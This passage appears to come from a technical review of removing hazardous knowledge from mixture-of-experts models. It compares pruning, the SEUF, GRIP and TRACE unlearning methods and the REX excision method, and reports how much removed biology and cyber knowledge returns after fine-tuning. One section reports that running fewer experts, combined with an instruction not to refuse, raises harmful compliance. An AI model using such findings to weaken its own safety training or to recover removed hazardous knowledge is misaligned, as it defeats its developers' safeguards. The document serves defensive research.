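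Multiple-choice tests can miss other damage. When Ali and colleagues replaced a quarter of the experts with their average outputs, the models kept 92% to 97% of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5% to 65% of their score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written solution, and at most 17% of their coding score. A steady MMLU score after a removal therefore does not show that the model can still write a working program. Jha also cites biomedical tests of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in which pruning made the model less factually reliable before its ordinary scores changed.

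Using fewer experts can also weaken a model's safety training. Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, tested a common way to speed up models, using only about two thirds of the usual number of experts for each token. They sent nine models 472 harmful requests, with and without added text that discourages refusal. When the added text was an instruction not to refuse, using fewer experts raised the share of requests that Qwen1.5-MoE answered harmfully from 46.6% to 65.0%. The share rose by 9.5 points in OLMoE and 6.6 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than 2 points in all three models. The other six models showed no significant rise, and two of them became safer.

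The three affected models have routers that do not rescale the chosen weights, so using fewer experts also shrinks the layer's output. This cannot fully explain the effect, because two of the unaffected models have the same kind of router. Refusals can also depend on a few particular experts, so a removal plan might disable some of them by accident. SteerMoE, a 2026 method by Fayyaz and colleagues, makes use of such dependence by switching selected experts on or off to make a model's answers safer and more faithful to a supplied document.

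Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues traced most of the weakening to when the model reads the prompt and writes its first few words. Their fix, SafeStart, runs the full number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then the reduced number. On 889 further requests, harmful answers in the three affected models rose by 5.8 to 21.4 points with fewer experts throughout, and by 0.6 to 2.6 points with SafeStart. SafeStart kept at least 85% of the speed gain at the batch sizes where that gain matters most.

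Disabling particular experts is a different change because each token still uses the full number of experts, and its effect on refusals could be smaller or larger. If refusals do weaken, an operator cannot simply apply the same fix of running every expert on the prompt. Doing so would reactivate the disabled virology experts when the model reads a question about virology, and experts that have been deleted cannot be run at all.

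## Unlearning by retraining selected experts

Disabling an expert takes away everything it does. Unlearning could be more selective, because further training might erase one subject from an expert and leave its other functions intact. Most methods adjust the model's weights θ to minimize a sum of two losses:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss rises if the model gets worse on the retain set. λ sets the weight of the retain loss. In an MoE model, training can lower the forget loss by routing tokens to the wrong experts, which hides the knowledge without erasing it. SEUF, GRIP and TRACE adapt unlearning to MoE models but differ in how many experts they retrain.

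### Gradient ascent, RMU and related methods

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the model's prediction error on the forget set. It has no retain term, and the error can rise without limit, so training too long ruins the whole model. Gradient difference adds a retain term, the prediction error on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the forget term level off, so the weight updates from that term shrink as the forget text becomes improbable.

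RMU changes the model's internal vectors instead of its predictions:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

Here h(x) is a token's vector at a chosen layer, h_0(x) is the original model's vector there, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term moves the vectors of forget tokens x_f toward a meaningless point, so that later layers can make little use of them. The second term keeps the vectors of retain tokens x_r at their original values.

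### Rerouting instead of erasing

Suppose a virology token normally goes to experts A and B. Training can raise the prediction error by changing A and B until they no longer help. It can also change the router so that the token goes to C and D, which never learned to process it. Both changes lower the forget loss, but the second leaves the knowledge in A and B. In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that training favors rerouting because one small matrix controls access to every expert in a layer. They also found larger gradients for the routers than for the experts, meaning that a small change to a router affected the loss more than an equally small change to an expert.

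*SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first described the problem. The study applied gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU to two MoE models and two dense ones, using the cybersecurity part of WMDP. The MoE models generally forgot less and lost more of their MMLU accuracy. Before unlearning, about 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite processed most of the forget tokens. During gradient ascent, the router gradually sent these tokens to other experts. Because of this expert selection shift, training stops reaching the original experts and damages the new ones, which the model may need for other subjects.

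The shift occurs even when the routers are frozen, because unlearning changes the vectors they receive. For example, a change to an expert in layer 5 affects the input of every router from layer 6 onward. When Zhuang and colleagues trained only the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE by gradient ascent, MMLU accuracy fell from 59.8% to 32.4%. It fell to 33.9% when they trained experts and routers together, and to 29.8% when they trained only the routers.

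Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Facts to Personas*, saw a similar shift in dense models with three small experts added to their layers. They trained the models to play 15 characters, then used gradient difference to make them forget two. Afterward, the models routed text for the other 13 characters to different experts than before in many layers.

Unlearning does not always severely damage a model's general ability. When Jin and colleagues tested RMU on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it substantially lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy and left MMLU accuracy at 82.4%. Gradient ascent reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy to chance but also cut MMLU accuracy from 82.4% to 28.1%. Zhuang and colleagues had found that RMU cut Qwen1.5-MoE's MMLU accuracy to 35.6%. The newer model is larger and the two teams chose their settings separately, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the gap between the RMU results.

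### SEUF: retraining one expert

SEUF selects the expert that the forget set uses most and trains only that expert and its entry in the router. Everything else stays frozen. It ranks experts by an affinity score, the average router weight an expert receives on a sample of the forget set:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{d} \frac{1}{|d|} \sum_{t \in d} w_i(t)$$

Here n is the number of texts in the sample, |d| is the length of text d in tokens, and w_i(t) is the weight of expert i for token t, or zero if the router does not pick that expert. A sample of 100,000 tokens is enough to identify the top experts. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 94% of the top six experts per layer in such a sample were also in the top six for the full forget set.

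To keep the router from moving tokens away from the chosen expert, SEUF adds an anchor loss to the objective:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \lVert g - a \rVert^2$$

Here g is the list of router weights in the expert's layer, and a is a list with 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for all others. The loss is smallest when the chosen expert receives all the weight, so minimizing it keeps that expert active while training changes the expert.

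The results for Qwen1.5-MoE, in percent, show much less collateral damage:

| Method | WMDP-Cyber without SEUF | WMDP-Cyber with SEUF | MMLU without SEUF | MMLU with SEUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.5 | 29.9 | 33.9 | 50.1 |
| Gradient difference | 29.6 | 24.5 | 29.7 | 53.0 |
| NPO | 34.5 | 32.0 | 46.1 | 54.7 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 25.4 | 35.6 | 53.5 |

The original model scored 41.9% on WMDP-Cyber and 59.8% on MMLU. Adding SEUF to gradient ascent left forgetting about the same but kept the MMLU score 16 points higher, by training only 0.06% of the parameters. The model had little knowledge to remove, however, since it started only 17 points above chance on WMDP-Cyber.

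As a control, Zhuang and colleagues applied RMU to a randomly chosen expert. In Qwen1.5-MoE, this left the WMDP-Cyber score at about 35%, compared with 25.4% for the selected expert, and barely lowered the MMLU score. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP-Cyber fell to 27.2% with the random expert and 28.6% with the selected one, but the random expert lowered MMLU by 2.4 points more. On a separate test of knowledge about famous people, the selected expert worked better in both models. The control therefore supports the selection method in three of four cases, each based on a single run.

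The anchor loss contributes little. On the test about famous people, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 54.4% on MMLU without it and 54.9% with it, and forgetting was equally complete. Most of the benefit probably comes from training such a small part of the model.

It is also doubtful that the selected expert stores the knowledge. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the top expert of other layers, MMLU stayed between 54.5% and 54.9% at similar levels of forgetting, as long as the affinity score was above 0.1. If one expert stored the knowledge, retraining an expert in a different layer should not work equally well. Retraining any heavily used expert may instead corrupt the vectors that later layers need to retrieve the answer.

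SEUF ranks experts by their use on the forget set alone, which can also favor experts that are used heavily on all text. Jin and colleagues warn of this and subtract each expert's use on general text. Bandarkar and colleagues exclude about 5% of experts as generalists before looking for single facts.

### GRIP: protecting the routes of harmless text

GRIP lets unlearning change all the experts but restricts how the routers may change, so that retain tokens keep their original experts. Let δ_j be the change to the router's vector for expert j, x a retain token's vector, and S(x) the set of experts the original router picked for it. GRIP requires

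$$\delta_j \cdot x = 0 \quad \text{if } j \in S(x)$$

$$\delta_j \cdot x \le \min_{k \in S(x)} s_k - s_j \quad \text{if } j \notin S(x)$$

where s_j and s_k are the original scores. An expert that processes a retain token must keep its score for that token. Any other expert's score may fall freely, or rise as long as the expert does not enter the top k.

In the earlier example with four experts, the scores were 2.0 for A, 1.5 for B, 1.0 for C and −1.0 for D, and the layer used two experts. If that token is in the retain set, A and B must keep their scores. C can rise by up to 0.5 and D by up to 2.5. (In practice GRIP leaves a small safety margin to avoid ties.)

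Checking these conditions for every retain token at every training step would take too much computation, so GRIP checks only the current batch. It first removes the part of the proposed change that would alter the scores of selected experts. It then samples the other conditions at random and corrects the change wherever it breaks one. The equalities limit what the router can learn. The vectors in Qwen3-30B-A3B have 2,048 entries, and each retain vector that points in a new direction removes one direction in which δ_j can move. With enough varied text, none would remain, so GRIP ignores directions in which the retain vectors barely vary.

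A version that needs less compute runs unlearning without restrictions and corrects the routers afterwards. For each layer, it computes the router that comes closest to giving the retain tokens their original scores after unlearning has changed their vectors. This addresses the weakness of a frozen router, whose scores shift because its inputs change while its weights stay the same.

Zhu and colleagues measured routing stability as the Jaccard similarity between the experts chosen before and after unlearning, averaged over retain text. With gradient difference on WMDP-Cyber, it was only 0.21, which means that about three of a token's eight experts stayed the same. GRIP kept it at 0.94 or higher with all four unlearning objectives they tried. The results with RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B also show the effect on accuracy:

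| Restriction on the routers | WMDP-Cyber (%) | MMLU (%) | Routing stability | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 35 | 0.43 | 1.0× |
| Router weights frozen | 26 | 32 | 0.57 | 1.0× |
| No score on retain text may change | 38 | 68 | 0.96 | 1.67× |
| GRIP during training | 24 | 65 | 0.96 | 1.71× |
| GRIP correction afterwards | 28 | 66 | 0.99 | 1.21× |

The original model scored about 70% on MMLU, so GRIP avoided most of the damage. Forbidding any change in the router's scores preserved slightly more of that performance, but the model then forgot much less. Researchers with full access to the weights could recover 11% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge from the model trained without GRIP and 3% from the one trained with it.

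These results suggest that most of the lost accuracy came from misrouting harmless text. When Zhu and colleagues protected the routes of the forget set instead of the retain set, MMLU accuracy reached only 41%. But stable routes are not enough to protect accuracy, because unlearning can damage what an expert computes even if the same tokens still reach it. Training with a frozen router kept more of the original routes than unrestricted training did, yet the resulting MMLU score was lower.

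GRIP also beat SEUF, which scored 58% on MMLU after unlearning with RMU in the same model. On Qwen1.5-MoE, Zhu and colleagues report 53% for SEUF and 61% to 63% for GRIP. The GRIP scores are higher than the 59.8% that Zhuang and colleagues measured for the model before unlearning. The two groups probably tested MMLU differently, since Zhu and colleagues generally put solved examples in the prompt and Zhuang and colleagues did not.

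Preserving the original routes may not be the right goal either. A model that had never seen the forget set would probably have learned somewhat different routes, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. The difference could be large if the removed subject is broad or closely tied to knowledge the model should keep.

### TRACE: protecting the experts that forget data uses

TRACE, the method that Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) present in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, starts from an imbalance in the training signal that each expert receives. A token changes an expert's weights only if the router sends it there. Suppose N_r retain tokens pass through the model and n_j of them reach expert j. The average gradient over all tokens is then

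$$\frac{1}{N_r} \sum_{\text{tokens reaching } j} \nabla_j \ell = \frac{n_j}{N_r} \times \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{\text{tokens reaching } j} \nabla_j \ell = p^r_j \, \bar g^r_j$$

Here ℓ is a token's prediction error and ∇_j ℓ is its gradient with respect to the expert's weights. The share of retain tokens that reach the expert is p^r_j, and the average gradient from those tokens is ḡ^r_j. The same step works for the forget set. With gradient difference, the expert's total gradient is therefore

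$$\nabla_j L = -p^f_j \, \bar g^f_j + \lambda \, p^r_j \, \bar g^r_j$$

(The derivation simplifies slightly. Through attention, one token's prediction error also depends on experts that processed earlier tokens. But the scaling still holds if each effect counts toward the token that the expert processed.)

Suppose an expert receives 40% of forget tokens and 2% of retain tokens. With λ = 1 and average gradients of equal size, the pressure to forget is 20 times as strong as the protection. Raising λ to 20 would balance the two for this expert, but an expert that receives 12% of both kinds of token would then get 20 times as much protection as pressure to forget, so no single value of λ suits both experts. A removal plan would naturally target the experts with the highest lift for the unwanted subject, but retain data protects those experts least.

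Damaging an expert that retain data rarely uses may still harm the model, because retain data is only a sample of what the model should still be able to do. Xie and colleagues use WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as retain data, while MMLU includes computer security and several biology subjects, whose questions may depend on the same experts as the forget set.

TRACE first selects experts with a standard rule for outliers. It computes the share of forget tokens that reaches each expert in the model and finds the quartiles Q1 and Q3, the values that a quarter and three quarters of the experts fall below. It selects every expert whose share is at least

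$$Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

If Q1 is 4% and Q3 is 12%, the threshold is 24%. The number of selected experts depends on how unevenly the router distributes the forget tokens, so the operator does not have to set it in advance. Training then changes only the selected experts.

The other step gives extra weight to retain tokens that reach the selected experts. If α_i is the weight of retain token i, and M_ik is 1 when that token reaches selected expert k and 0 otherwise, TRACE finds the weights that minimize

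$$\sum_k \left( \frac{1}{N_r} \sum_i M_{ik}\, \alpha_i - p^f_k \right)^2 + \gamma \sum_i (\alpha_i - 1)^2, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 1$$

The first part brings each expert's weighted share of retain tokens closer to its share of forget tokens. In the example, the retain tokens reaching the expert would need a weight of 20 to match the two shares exactly. The second part keeps weights from growing that large, and γ controls its strength. This step added about 5% to training time in the researchers' test.

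The table gives results in percent for two models. ESFT, the main alternative, trains the most-used experts in every layer without reweighting retain tokens.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: Cyber | Qwen1.5-MoE: Bio | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: Cyber | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: Bio | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 65.4 | 59.5 | 39.5 | 58.6 | 56.7 |
| Gradient difference | 26.6 | 24.7 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 32.7 | 37.2 |
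| SEUF | 25.5 | 26.7 | 49.2 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 45.5 |
| ESFT | 30.0 | 26.6 | 53.2 | 25.9 | 24.0 | 51.0 |
| TRACE, selection only | 28.1 | 25.1 | 57.3 | 25.7 | 24.2 | 53.4 |
| TRACE | 27.5 | 26.6 | 58.2 | 26.5 | 26.2 | 55.4 |

TRACE lowered each model's MMLU score by only 1.3 points while bringing both WMDP scores close to chance. Nearly all of the improvement over gradient difference came from training only the selected experts. Reweighting to correct the imbalance in protection added 0.9 points on MMLU in one model and 2.1 in the other.

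Reweighting had a larger effect when Xie and colleagues removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The score for related knowledge that the model should keep was 55.2 without reweighting and 66.0 with it. The original model scored 62.5, so some of the gain came from learning the retain text rather than from protecting old knowledge.

A simpler remedy is to change the retain data. Gradient difference performed about as well as TRACE when it used harmless biology and cybersecurity text instead of WikiText. The routing of such text is more similar to that of the forget set, so including it helps protect the experts that unlearning affects. A developer who can collect good retain data close to the forbidden subject may not need TRACE.

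### One expert or several

Zhuang and colleagues found that retraining one expert works best. With gradient ascent on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, at the same level of forgetting, the MMLU score stayed at 51.0% when one expert was retrained. The score fell to 46.5% with six experts in one layer and to 25.7% with six spread over different layers. They suggest that changes in several layers disrupt one another. Retraining four shared experts along with the single routed one lowered the score to 35.5%, presumably because every token passes through shared experts.

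Zhu et al. and Xie et al. object that the model routes the forget set to many experts, so one expert cannot account for all the knowledge. Zeng et al. found similar overlap between experts in their dense models with added experts. Forcing a model to use any one of its three experts barely changed its answers, so no single expert was responsible for a character.

The disagreement has a plausible explanation in an experiment by Zhu and colleagues. They combined both choices of experts with both ways of restricting the router, again using RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and measured MMLU accuracy:

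| Restriction on the router | One expert trained | All experts trained |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, as in SEUF | 58% | 47% |
| Fixed limits, as in GRIP | 60% | 65% |

Zhuang and colleagues found that training one expert does less damage with a penalty, but training all of them is better with fixed limits. Training all of them with fixed limits also left less knowledge for the researchers to recover with full access to the weights, 3% compared with 7%. Changing more experts shifts the token vectors more, which harms routing unless something holds the routes in place.

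The training loss also matters. Zhuang and colleagues compared different numbers of experts using gradient ascent, which has no retain term to limit the damage as more experts change. TRACE trains several experts with a retain term, and even without reweighting it kept more MMLU accuracy than SEUF.

That comparison is somewhat uneven. Xie and colleagues report one MMLU score for biology and cybersecurity, so they apparently trained the same model to forget both subjects together. This is harder to do with a single expert than the cybersecurity test for which Zhuang and colleagues designed SEUF. Xie and colleagues also trained SEUF at twice the learning rate that Zhuang and colleagues report, which may have caused extra damage.

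The SEUF experiments give only mixed support for using one expert. In Mixtral, ESFT trained 14% of the parameters and SEUF trained 0.41%, but both brought WMDP-Cyber to about 26% and kept MMLU at about 64%. The two methods also tied on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and SEUF was clearly better only on Qwen1.5-MoE. Training many experts therefore does not always cause the collapse seen with six experts in different layers. The choice of experts and the training settings probably matter as much as how many experts are trained.

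The evidence suggests that hazardous knowledge is spread over several experts. Retraining just one can make the model fail a test, because an answer may depend on a long chain of computations that a single damaged expert can interrupt. The other experts may still hold most of the knowledge.

### Missing relearning tests

None of the three groups fine-tuned its models after unlearning, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back. They tested other forms of recovery. Zhuang and colleagues used automatically optimized prompts and failed to recover forgotten facts about famous people. Zhu and colleagues found that changing the form of the prompt raised WMDP-Cyber accuracy by an average of 4.5 points after GRIP and 8.5 after SEUF.

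Results from other unlearning methods give reason for doubt. Jin and colleagues found that RMU's effect on MoE models largely disappeared after ordinary fine-tuning, but they did not test SEUF, GRIP or TRACE. In dense models, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that the methods that looked best before relearning often lost the most afterwards. It also shows that relearning tests of gradient ascent need careful interpretation, because relearning can repair general damage to the model. After gradient ascent had severely damaged the dense model Zephyr-7B, relearning raised its general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%, so part of the rise in its score on the forbidden subject came from this general repair.

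A relearning test could also help determine how many experts to retrain. If retraining one expert is enough, models unlearned with SEUF and GRIP should recover the removed knowledge at similar speeds after fine-tuning on unrelated text. If the knowledge survives in the other experts, the SEUF model should recover it faster.

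## Moving hazardous knowledge into added experts and deleting them

Unlearning leaves the retrained experts in the model, where later training can change them back. A developer could instead add new experts to a finished model, train it to use them for the dangerous subject, and delete them before release. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) describes an early version of this idea for image classifiers that had learned from corrupted data. The method redirects the corruptions into added parameters and then deletes those parameters. In one test, accuracy on the corrupted data fell from 99% to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

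Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory developed REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts) to move hazardous knowledge in large MoE language models into added experts, which are then deleted. REX starts from an ordinary pretrained model, so a developer can apply it without training a model from scratch.

### How REX works

The developer runs target text and general text through the model and counts how often the router picks each expert. In every layer, the developer copies the eight experts whose share of target tokens most exceeds their share of general tokens, along with their router entries. The copies become the removable experts. The developer also scales the originals down by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the model and subject. At full strength the originals would compete with the copies for target tokens, but setting them to zero would severely damage general ability.

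Each copy starts with the same router entry as its original, so a virology token that used to reach the original now tends to reach both. Further training has to separate them. In this training, target text can change only the added experts and the routers, while general text can change only the original experts and the routers. Everything else, including the attention layers and shared experts, stays frozen. The developer also blocks the added experts whenever general text passes through, so the original experts have to process it alone. Their stored knowledge of the target subject should fade because nothing reinforces it.

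The block exists only during this stage. When the finished model runs, the router scores every expert, so it has to keep general tokens away from the added ones by itself. Two extra losses train it to do so. If z is the average share of the router's weight that goes to added experts in a batch, the first loss is

$$L_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_h \max(0,\ \tau_h - z) & \text{on target text} \\ \lambda_s \max(0,\ z - \tau_s) & \text{on general text} \end{cases}$$

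where λ_h and λ_s set the strength of each part. With the usual settings of τ_h = 0.75 and τ_s = 0.02, the loss disappears once the added experts receive at least 75% of the weight on target text and at most 2% on general text.

An added expert can satisfy the 2% limit and still take a place among the top k, which displaces an original expert. The second loss prevents this by comparing scores on general tokens:

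$$L_{\text{rank}} = \text{average of } \max\bigl(0,\ \delta - (s_k - h_{\max})\bigr)$$

Here s_k is the k-th highest score among the original experts, h_max is the highest score of any added expert, and δ is 0.1. If s_k is 1.5 and h_max is 1.45, the loss is 0.05. It reaches zero when h_max falls to 1.4.

The developer then removes the added experts and keeps a private copy. Some of the knowledge remains in the rest of the model, so the developer applies RMU to the remaining experts in three early layers. RMU scrambles the model's internal vectors for target text. Finally, the developer puts the stored experts back, fine-tunes the whole model on ordinary instructions, and removes the added experts again. If the router keeps sending target-related tokens to the added experts during fine-tuning, removing those experts should also remove most of what the model relearns about the subject. One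 training run thus produces a full model for trusted users and a public model without the added experts.

### Results in six settings

Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2, which each have 256 routed experts per layer, and on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which has 128. They tested biology and cybersecurity separately. According to InternLM's *Intern S2 Preview*, Intern-S2 is a further-pretrained Qwen3.5 with extensive training on scientific tasks. The three models therefore represent only two independent families. The target text came from the collections released with WMDP, and the general text came from FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages.

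REX was compared with nine general-purpose unlearning methods, including RMU, gradient difference and NPO. The comparison did not include SEUF, GRIP or TRACE. Methods that lost more than half of the original score on any of four general tests were set aside. The models produced by the remaining methods then went through the same fine-tuning on 250 million tokens.

The table gives WMDP accuracy in percent, the share of above-chance accuracy that REX removed, and the share of that removal that remained after fine-tuning. Both shares are defined earlier.

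| Setting | Original model | REX before fine-tuning | REX after fine-tuning | Lowest other method after fine-tuning | Share removed | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 76.0 | 87% | 80% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 75.6 | 92% | 53% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 60.8 | 84% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 40.6 | 90% | 103% |
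| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 40.1 | 96% | 89% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 35.5 | 83% | 79% |

On Qwen3.5 biology, 69% of the original above-chance accuracy was still missing after fine-tuning. With RMU, accuracy rebounded to 78.3%, leaving only 8% of the above-chance accuracy missing. A low score before fine-tuning did not reliably predict a low score afterward. On Gemma 4 biology, gradient difference scored 28.6% before fine-tuning, lower than REX, and 77.4% afterward.

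The results are weaker elsewhere. On Intern-S2 biology, nearly half of the removal was lost, and the public model ended at 55.0%. On Gemma 4 cybersecurity, REX finished 1.5 points below the unlearning method PDU, a gap close to the noise in such a test. PDU also left MMLU accuracy 1.2 points higher. In the same setting, REX cut Gemma 4's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 71.4% to 53.6%, although fine-tuning brought it back to 69.9%.

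### What excision does and what cleanup does

Jin and colleagues emphasize a comparison on Qwen3.5 biology in which excision lowered WMDP accuracy from 80.8% to 32.4% and MMLU accuracy only from 80.1% to 77.2%. This makes it look as though the added experts held nearly all the knowledge. But RMU had already changed the rest of the model in both versions. Measuring each step separately gives a different picture (WMDP accuracy in percent):

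| Setting | After relocation, all experts present | Excision only | RMU only, on the original model | Excision and RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 81.8 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 32.4 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 79.4 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 29.6 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 76.2 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 43.2 | 31.8 | 28.2 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 57.9 | 45.1 | 30.9 | 26.3 |
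| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 49.6 | 48.1 | 30.9 | 29.4 |

Excision alone lowered Qwen3.5's biology score by 18.9 points, and the cleanup lowered it by another 30.5. Excision lowered Gemma 4's cybersecurity score by only 1.5 points. RMU alone produced a lower score than excision alone in every setting, so most of the drop in score before fine-tuning comes from the same kind of unlearning that REX is supposed to improve on.

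Putting the added experts back raises Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% to 80.8%, and Jin and colleagues conclude that these experts store the knowledge. However, the model scored 62.9% without them before the RMU cleanup, so what remained was enough to answer many of the questions. The added experts may instead let tokens bypass the experts that RMU scrambles in layers 7 to 9. Once the added experts are back in those layers, the router sends biology tokens mainly to them. Later layers would then receive usable vectors again and could draw on knowledge they already stored. Restoring the added experts in only those three layers would test this explanation.

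Deleting the added experts lowers WMDP accuracy more than deleting the same number of random original experts. In the biology test on Intern-S2, Jin and colleagues deleted eight random original experts per layer, using five different draws. WMDP accuracy stayed at 78.9% on average, compared with 64.3% when they deleted the added experts. MMLU accuracy was about the same, at 82.4% and 82.3%. However, the random experts handled much less biology text. After relocation, the added experts received 65% to 76% of the router's weight on biology text across the three models, while eight average experts out of 256 would receive about 3%. A fairer control would delete original experts that handle a similar amount of biology text.

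### How much knowledge moves

In four of the six settings, including Qwen3.5 biology, Jin and colleagues set the added experts' learning rate to zero during relocation. The copies therefore held only what they had inherited from their sources, plus a little random noise, and the target text trained only the routers. Knowledge in the other 248 experts of a Qwen3.5 layer could not move into the copies. It could only fade, and the 62.9% that remained after excision suggests that much of it persisted.

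"Relocation" overstates what happens in these settings. The router learns to prefer copies of experts that were already used more for target text than for general text, and the weakened originals adapt to general text. In the two other settings, Intern-S2 biology and Gemma 4 biology, the copies did learn from target text, but excision alone removed no more than it did on Qwen3.5.

An ablation, in which the researchers left out parts of the method, points the same way. On Intern-S2 biology, they measured accuracy with all experts present and again after excision, before any cleanup:

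| Parts used | All experts present | After excision | Removed by excision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full relocation method | 79.4 | 64.3 | 15.1 |
| General text can use the added experts | 80.7 | 65.9 | 14.8 |
| No routing losses | 84.0 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Only the rule on which experts each text can update | 84.2 | 68.4 | 15.8 |

Excision lowers the score by about 15 points whichever parts of the method are present. The full method has the lowest score after excision mainly because relocation had already lowered the complete model's score by 4 points compared with the original. Jin and colleagues instead take this lowest score as evidence that the method's parts work together. The extra parts seem to erase some biology knowledge from the model altogether, without moving more of it into the removable experts. Each row is a single run, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

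The routers also missed their targets. On cybersecurity text, the added experts received only 35% to 47% of the weight, compared with the intended 65% to 75%. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the smaller collection of cybersecurity text, which allowed about 7 million target tokens of relocation training, compared with roughly 160 million for biology. For biology on Intern-S2, the added experts still received 20% of the weight on general text, ten times the intended limit. Deleting them lowered MMLU accuracy by 1 point, so other experts could evidently take over most of that work.

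### Damage to neighboring subjects

Before fine-tuning, overall MMLU accuracy fell by 4 to 5.6 points in the biology settings. The ten neighboring subjects, in biology and health, make up 15% of the questions but account for 57% to 75% of this drop. The four neighboring subjects for cybersecurity, all in computer science, make up 3% of the questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Setting | Neighboring subjects: original | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | All others: original | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
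|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 86.9 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 88.7 | 68.2 | 76.8 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 81.5 | 59.8 | 66.5 | 73.1 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 81.8 | 58.5 | 65.3 | 82.5 | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 87.4 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 69.7 | 47.3 | 59.2 | 74.5 | 72.7 | 73.8 |

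A model that loses 20 points in biology and health would be noticeably worse for a medical student or a hospital. RMU can be more selective. Applied alone to Intern-S2, it left neighboring subjects at 85.8%, compared with 68.2% for REX. Jin and colleagues read this as a sign that RMU suppresses answers to the WMDP questions while leaving the related knowledge in place. That may be true, but a developer who wants to remove dangerous virology and keep ordinary medicine would still count the loss under REX as a cost. (On Gemma 4, RMU did about as much damage to these subjects as REX.)

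The choice of general text probably contributes to the problem. REX trains the routers to separate specialist biology from educational web pages, which cover every subject. That comparison doesn't teach them to tell dangerous biology from harmless biology. Adding harmless biology papers to the general text might help, as similar data did for gradient difference, but Jin and colleagues did not try it.

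### Fine-tuning the public model itself

The main results after fine-tuning come from a procedure that only the developer can carry out. The added experts were in place throughout the fine-tuning, and Jin and colleagues excised them at the end. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts and has to fine-tune what is left. Jin and colleagues ran this test as an ablation, giving the excised and cleaned model the same 250 million tokens. WMDP accuracy rose much further:

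| Setting | Fine-tuned with added experts, then excised | Fine-tuned without added experts | RMU only, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 42.8 | 63.0 | 78.8 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 55.0 | 64.6 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 41.3 | 55.7 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 27.3 | 35.9 | 43.5 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 29.8 | 35.9 | 44.7 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 34.0 | 35.7 | 37.6 |

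Without the added experts, only 40% of the removal survived in biology on Qwen3.5, 35% on Intern-S2 and 51% on Gemma 4. About 70% to 74% survived in the cybersecurity settings. These figures are more relevant to judging an open-weight release than the 53% to 83% that survived in biology when the developer did the fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning, biology accuracy was 63.0% on Qwen3.5 and 64.6% on Intern-S2, almost the same as the 62.9% and 64.3% measured after excision and before the RMU cleanup. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning reversed the effect of RMU but not that of excision. If so, excision removed about a third of the above-chance accuracy, and that loss lasts through ordinary fine-tuning, while the cleanup only suppressed the rest. In the other four settings, accuracy stayed 7 to 15 points below the level after excision alone, so some of the cleanup's effect survived.

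This would also explain why fine-tuning with the added experts in place helps. Biology-related tokens then mostly bypass the scrambled experts, so training should do little to repair them. The public model would still contain much of the knowledge in suppressed form. Nobody has reported the results of a second round of fine-tuning that starts from the finished public model, but a score near 63% on Qwen3.5 biology would not be surprising.

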